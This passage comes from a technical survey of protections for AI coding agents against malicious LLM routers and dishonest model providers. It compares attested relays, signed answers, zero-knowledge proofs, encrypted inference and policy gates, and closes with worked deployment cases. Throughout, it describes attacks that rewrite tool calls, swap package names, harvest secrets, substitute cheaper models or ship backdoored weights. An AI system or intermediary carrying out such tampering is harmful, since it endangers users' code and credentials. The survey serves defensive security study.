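3. The enclave passes the router key and a few labels, such as the model's name, to the host. The host checks the customer's account and replies with the name of a provider, the name of a destination policy and an access key for the provider. No field in the reply can hold a network address.
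4. The enclave looks up the destination in a list that is part of its measured image. It connects to that address, checks the provider's TLS certificate and forwards the prompt byte for byte, with the provider's key in place of the customer's.
5. The enclave returns the answer piece by piece, also unchanged. It passes on the end marker only if the provider finished, so a truncated answer looks incomplete to the agent.
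6. The enclave reports token counts, status and timing to the host, which bills the customer.

If a provider account fails before any of the answer has arrived, the enclave requests another account from the host. Once the client has received part of an answer, the enclave doesn't retry, because a retry could leave the client with pieces of two different answers.

Unlike sign-c, AEGIS needs no cooperation from the provider, which receives an ordinary request. The agent also doesn't have to wait for a final signature before acting on a tool call, because the attested connection protects each piece of the answer as it arrives.

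### Reading 851 lines

The helper's checks are useful only if it expects the right measurement. Xie and colleagues want each user, or the user's own coding agent, to read the relay's source code, rebuild it, compare the hashes and confirm that the operator has listed the release in a public log. This is realistic only for a small program, so they kept the relay to 851 lines. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for OpenGradient's open-source gateway, which also runs provider selection and payment code in its enclave.

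To test whether coding agents could do this review, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in the code. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither flagged the clean version. Codex missed a mismatch between a destination's address and its path, and a change that let the host control the model named in the prompt, either of which could matter to a customer. Xie and colleagues treat the result as an early sign that agents can review a small relay, not as proof that such a review is complete. An operator trying to deceive reviewers would also disguise a fault more carefully than a researcher running a test.

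### Attacks blocked, and time added

Xie and colleagues tried four attacks from the study of 428 routers: rewriting a tool call, swapping a package name, making either change only after a trigger, and searching the traffic for secrets. All four worked against an ordinary router, but none worked against AEGIS. The AEGIS result, like sign-c's perfect rejection rate, follows from the design, since the operator has no plain text to search or change.

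The attempts to manipulate the enclave through the host are more informative about the implementation. Xie and colleagues had the host name an unknown provider, which the enclave refused. They also had a server try to redirect a request to an attacker's address, and the enclave did not follow the redirect. When they gave the host a different model name from the one in the prompt, the enclave still sent the prompt unchanged. The host could choose among three approved destinations but couldn't add one.

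AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 for the same relay outside an enclave, so the enclave accounts for about 2. The delay grows with request size, to 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four. Opening a session takes another 12 milliseconds. These delays are small compared with the total time of the test requests, which was about one second.

### What the operator can still learn

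The operator still sees the provider, the account, the size of each message and the timing of each piece of the answer. Researchers cited by Xie and colleagues reconstructed the text of streamed answers from token lengths. The operator is better placed to do this than an outsider on the network, because it sees every message and can collect training examples through its own provider accounts.

The relay also repackages each answer into new encrypted records, which removes any padding the provider added at the TLS level. Random text inside the answer, like the text OpenAI adds, should survive because the relay copies every byte. The enclave could add its own padding, which the operator couldn't switch off, but the prototype doesn't do this.

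The operator also owns the provider accounts. If a provider lets account holders look up past requests, the operator could read the prompts there, and the enclave couldn't prevent it.

Xie and colleagues assume that the provider and the model are honest and that the enclave's hardware is sound. On Amazon's servers, the operator can't attach a device to the memory as it could on its own machine. But Amazon both runs the servers and vouches for the enclaves, so the client has to trust Amazon. The client also has to check where the traffic goes next. The prototype supports OpenAI, Google's Gemini and OpenRouter, and OpenRouter is another router that can read all of any request sent to it.

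### Routers that choose the model

People also use routers to switch providers when one fails, or to pick a suitable model for each question. AEGIS doesn't show the client whether the router made these choices fairly.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) lets the client set conditions for each request. For example, the client might require the router to start with provider A, use provider B only if A times out, make at most two attempts and charge agreed prices. An enclave allows only what both these conditions and the operator's policy permit. Afterwards it signs a record of every attempt, the provider's token count, the price and a hash of the complete answer.

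The client checks this record against its conditions. In one test, the researchers deleted the failed first attempt from a record, so it showed only provider B. The client rejected the record because it had not authorised B as a starting point. The whole mechanism added about 0.4 milliseconds in tests on a single computer. In a separate test, 30 real requests through an Amazon enclave succeeded.

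This router needs more trusted code than AEGIS because the enclave has to interpret conditions and prices and build the provider's request. Its signed record arrives after the answer, so Wang and Tian advise waiting for it before taking any irreversible action. The record identifies the provider and the model name the router requested, but a dishonest provider could still have run a different model.

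Some routers choose models by a private method, typically by comparing the prompt with a library of example questions, each linked to a model that handles it well. In *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the router commits to this library and to the extra instructions it may add to prompts, and an independent auditor reviews both. For each request, the router gives a zero-knowledge proof that the library search led to the chosen model, and another that it kept the client's messages and added only approved text. The provider signs the request it received and the answer it gave.

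Proving the choice of model took 21.92 seconds, and proving the changes to the prompt took 4.24 seconds. The customer waited only 4.08 seconds longer, presumably because the router could work on the proofs while the model was answering. If the router chose a model once and used it for the whole conversation, the extra wait fell to 0.11 seconds per turn. Yao and colleagues assume that providers are honest and don't collude with the router. The client never sees the added text, so it relies on the auditor's judgement of what the router may add.

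### Leaving the router nothing to read

If the model itself runs in an enclave, the client can encrypt its prompt for that enclave and needs to trust no router at all. A Stanford group built a prototype of this in May 2025. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe four steps:

1. The user's device and the enclave create fresh keys and derive a shared secret from them.
2. The device checks attestation from the AMD processor and the NVIDIA H100 GPU, and compares the measurement of the server's software with a published value.
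3. The device and the enclave encrypt and sign every message, and number the messages so that nobody can replay or reorder them.
4. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

A router between them could forward these messages but not read them or change them undetected. New keys for each session also prevent someone who later steals a long-term key from decrypting old conversations. The attestation has to cover the key from the first step, or the relay attack described earlier would work.

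The user has to trust AMD and NVIDIA but should not have to trust the cloud company. However, users of the public demonstration also had to trust Microsoft, because the demonstration ran on Azure virtual machines that included closed code outsiders couldn't inspect. Biderman and colleagues also warn that nobody has audited the prototype.

Attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each chat. After that, the protection added less than 1% to the response time for a model with 32 billion weights and prompts of about 8,000 tokens. Smaller models slowed more at the loads typical of online chat, by about 28.5% for a model with 3 billion weights and about 4.6% for one with 8 billion.

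Providers of leading closed models don't generally offer such enclaves. *TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps prompts from the router without an enclave or any change at the provider. The agent and the router act as a single TLS client and split the key for outgoing messages between them. The agent contributes the prompt, the router contributes its access key for the provider, and a joint computation produces the encrypted request without showing either party the other's contribution. The router later gives the agent its share of the key for incoming messages, so only the agent can read the answer.

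The router still has to bill the customer for an answer it can't read, so the agent reports the token count and proves in zero knowledge that the count comes from the provider's encrypted response. Hiding each party's contribution to the request added 0.19 seconds and 0.58 MB. Li and colleagues report these as increases of 14.29% and 1.36%, which implies that the rest of the joint computation takes about 1.3 seconds and 43 MB. That could be a heavy load for an agent that makes hundreds of requests a day.

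The security proofs assume that the router follows the protocol and tries only to learn secrets or gain money within its rules. The routers that injected malicious code would not necessarily follow the protocol. Li and colleagues discuss extending the design to cover routers that break it.

### Who has a reason to adopt each protection

A protection that requires everyone to act at once will probably never be adopted. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that detecting bad routers can't solve the problem and that defences have to suit the interests of users, routers and providers. It combines existing techniques into a phased plan, with each phase meant to benefit its adopters immediately. A prototype compatible with LiteLLM kept the router's usual functions with acceptable overhead and improved users' privacy.

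The same principle suggests an order for the protections described here.

Users can start by setting up a policy gate, a sandbox and a secrets manager without anyone's permission. These also limit damage from the model's own mistakes.

An honest router operator could then move its relay into an enclave. Xie and colleagues point out that customers can't otherwise tell an honest operator from a dishonest one. A company could require its staff to use only attested routers, which would give operators a commercial reason to offer them. The operator would also lose less in a break-in, since an intruder on the host would find no prompts.

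Providers could start signing answers without waiting for one another. Luo and colleagues note that sign-c protects users as soon as their own provider signs. They suggest putting the signature in a single extra header, which older software would ignore. Signing also helps protect a provider's reputation, because the provider can show that a malicious command under its name came from somewhere else.

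Proofs of inference will probably be the last of these protections to be adopted, because they cost the most and the provider under suspicion has to pay for them. A provider might accept the cost if a large customer insisted. A model developer could also demand proofs from a cloud company that runs its model, since the developer's reputation would suffer if the cloud company secretly ran a cheaper version.

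### Which protection covers which misbehaviour

In the table below, "prevented" means the misbehaviour can't succeed against a client that performs its checks, although the other party can still refuse to answer. "Detected" means the client can find out afterwards, "limited" means the protection reduces the harm or stops some cases, and "untouched" means it makes no difference. The first row gives the assumption behind each column, and the cells add any further conditions.

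| Misbehaviour | Policy gate and sandbox | Signed answers | Attested router | Attested model host | Sampled proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumption** | The attack breaks a local rule | The provider's key is secret, and the client got its public key independently of the router | The enclave is sound and the provider is honest | The enclave is sound and the measured code is trustworthy | The weight commitment is the right one, and the provider can't predict which answers it must prove |
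| Router rewrites a tool call | Limited | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Detected, in proved answers |
| Router copies the prompt | Limited, if secrets stay out of prompts | Untouched, unless the client also encrypts the prompt | Prevented | Prevented | Untouched |
| Router uses a different model | Untouched | Prevented, if the signature identifies the model | Limited to approved destinations | Prevented, if the code checks the weights | Detected, in proved answers |
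| Provider stores the prompt | Limited, if secrets stay out of prompts | Untouched | Untouched | Prevented, if the code can't store or export it | Untouched |
| Provider runs a cheaper model | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Prevented, if the code checks the weights | Detected, if enough of the work is wrong |
| Provider changes the hidden prompt | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Prevented, if the code fixes the prompt | Detected, if the commitment covers the prompt |
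| Promised weights contain a backdoor | Limited | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

An attested router and signed answers each stop a router from rewriting tool calls. Using both is still worthwhile because, if someone broke the router's enclave, the client could detect a changed command by checking the signature. The signature wouldn't reveal copying, so the client's privacy would depend on the enclave alone. AEGIS passes on every byte unchanged, so even a simple signature over the raw answer would remain valid.

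The attested model host covers the most attacks in the table, but a single enclave failure would remove all of that protection. Although the policy gate stops far fewer attacks outright, it is the only protection in the table that has any effect on a backdoor.

In each of the following three cases, a coding agent has to fix a failing build in a company's private repository, and the model replies with an edit to one file and the command `pip install requests`. The client should make its privacy checks before it sends the code, check the origin and safety of the command before running it, and leave slow checks on the computation until later.

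### Case one: a closed model through an ordinary router

The router can read and change everything, and neither it nor the provider offers any evidence.

1. Before the agent starts, the company decides whether the router may see this code at all. It also moves passwords and keys out of the agent's reach.
2. When the answer arrives, the policy gate checks the command. It allows `requests` and would stop the misspelt `reqeusts`.
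3. A second model reviews the command and the file edit. It runs on the company's own machine, or at a provider the company contacts without going through the router.
4. The sandbox runs the command with access to only the project folder and approved addresses.
5. Before anyone merges the fix, a programmer and a security scanner examine the edit itself, not the agent's summary of it.

The router still has the company's code, and the company still doesn't know which model answered. Test questions sent through the router could suggest that the model was substituted, but they wouldn't show whether the router or the provider did it.

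Adding the gate and the reviewer together gives less protection than their separate results suggest. Suppose the gate stops 40% of malicious calls and the reviewer 60%, which is within the range that Fu and colleagues measured. The share that gets past both is:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{gate misses}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses} \mid \text{gate misses})$$

If the gate and the reviewer missed calls independently, 24% (0.6 × 0.4) would get through both. If the gate also missed every call the reviewer missed, 40% would. The true figure is probably between these, because both checks are weak against edits to existing project files, which the sandbox also allows.

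The final inspection is then the main defence against a weakness planted in the fix. It helps if the programmer and the scanner check the edit exactly as it is on disk. Passing the tests is not enough, as the tampered Django fixes showed.

If the company replaced the router with an attested one, the router could no longer copy or rewrite traffic. The company would keep steps 2 to 5 to protect against the model's own mistakes and backdoors.

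### Case two: an open-weight model on an attested host

Here the company picks a model with published weights, and the provider runs it in an enclave on an AMD processor and NVIDIA GPUs.

1. Before the first request, the company gets the hash of the weights from the model's developer, not from the provider. It accepts the measurement of the provider's software only if someone it trusts has rebuilt the software and read the code, including the part that checks the weights.
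2. At the start of a session, the client makes the six checks on the processor's report and confirms that the software has checked the GPU. It then encrypts the repository's code for the enclave, so any router on the way carries only encrypted data.
3. When the answer arrives, the client checks that nobody has altered it. It can also keep a signed receipt.
4. The gate and the sandbox check the command as before, since the model itself might suggest a harmful package.
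5. From time to time, the company picks some past answers at random and checks them against its own copy of the model, using the same random numbers as the provider.

The last step is possible because the weights are public. It can run slowly in the background, and the provider can't prepare for it because the company chooses the answers afterwards. If the provider used a cheaper model for 10% of answers, checking 30 answers would expose it with this probability, assuming that each check recognises a substituted answer:

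$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

A company without suitable hardware could rent it elsewhere, but it would then have to limit the checks to answers that contain nothing confidential.

A provider with a key extracted from one chip could defeat steps 1 to 3 at once by forging the processor's report, and with it the evidence about the software, the weights and the receipts. The repeated runs would still expose a cheaper model because they don't depend on the hardware, and the gate would still stop an unlisted package. But if the provider ran the correct model and copied the code, none of the five steps would reveal the copying. A second, independent safeguard is therefore most useful for protecting privacy. It could be, for example, evidence from another chip maker or proof that the machine is in a known cloud company's building.

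Cryptography might eventually offer an alternative for open models. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol that lets a client run a model on an outside server without revealing its queries, and check the result. The protocol is meant for devices such as phones, which can't run large models themselves.

Even if the hardware is sound, the developer may have planted a backdoor in the weights, and an observer can still see the size and timing of the messages.

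### Case three: a provider that signs answers and supplies sampled proofs

No major provider offers this combination yet, but its parts exist as prototypes. The model is closed, and the request may still pass through a router.

1. The company gets the provider's public key and weight commitment from the provider's own website, and compares the commitment with the one in a public log.
2. The client attaches a nonce and encrypts the prompt for the provider, as sign-c's sealing does.
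3. When the answer arrives, the client checks the signature before it runs the command. The signature should also cover the provider's commitment to the record of its computation, so that the provider can't change the record later.
4. The gate and the sandbox check the command.
5. The client then decides at random whether to ask for a proof, and checks it in the background.

The client should wait until the provider has signed before choosing which answers the provider must prove. If the provider made the choice, or knew it in advance, it could run the promised model only for those answers.

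Suppose the agent makes 200 requests a day and the client asks for proofs of 1% of the answers, or two a day. A provider that used a cheap model for every answer would almost certainly fail the first proof. One that did so for 10% of answers would have a 90% chance of being caught within 22 proofs, or 11 days. By then, the agent would have acted on about 220 answers from the cheap model. That may be tolerable when the concern is whether the company got what it paid for.

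Before an action the company can't undo, such as changing a production database, the client could request a proof of that particular answer and wait for the result. It should still sample other answers at random, because otherwise the provider could learn to be honest only when such actions are involved.

The signature and the proof fail in different ways. Unlike a signature, a proof can expose the use of a cheap model. A thief with a stolen signing key could forge an answer with a valid signature, but couldn't produce a matching proof without the committed weights. The client would discover the forgery only if it asked for a proof, so the gate and the sandbox would be its immediate defence.

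Both checks fail if the client gets the key and the commitment through a malicious router, which could replace them with its own. They also fail if the provider committed to a small model under a large model's name from the start. Only independent tests of the committed model could reveal this.

The provider can also read the company's code, because sealing protects it only from the router. Running the model in an enclave as well would prevent this, unless the hardware was compromised. In that case the code would no longer be private, but the company could still use the proofs to check which weights had produced the answers.
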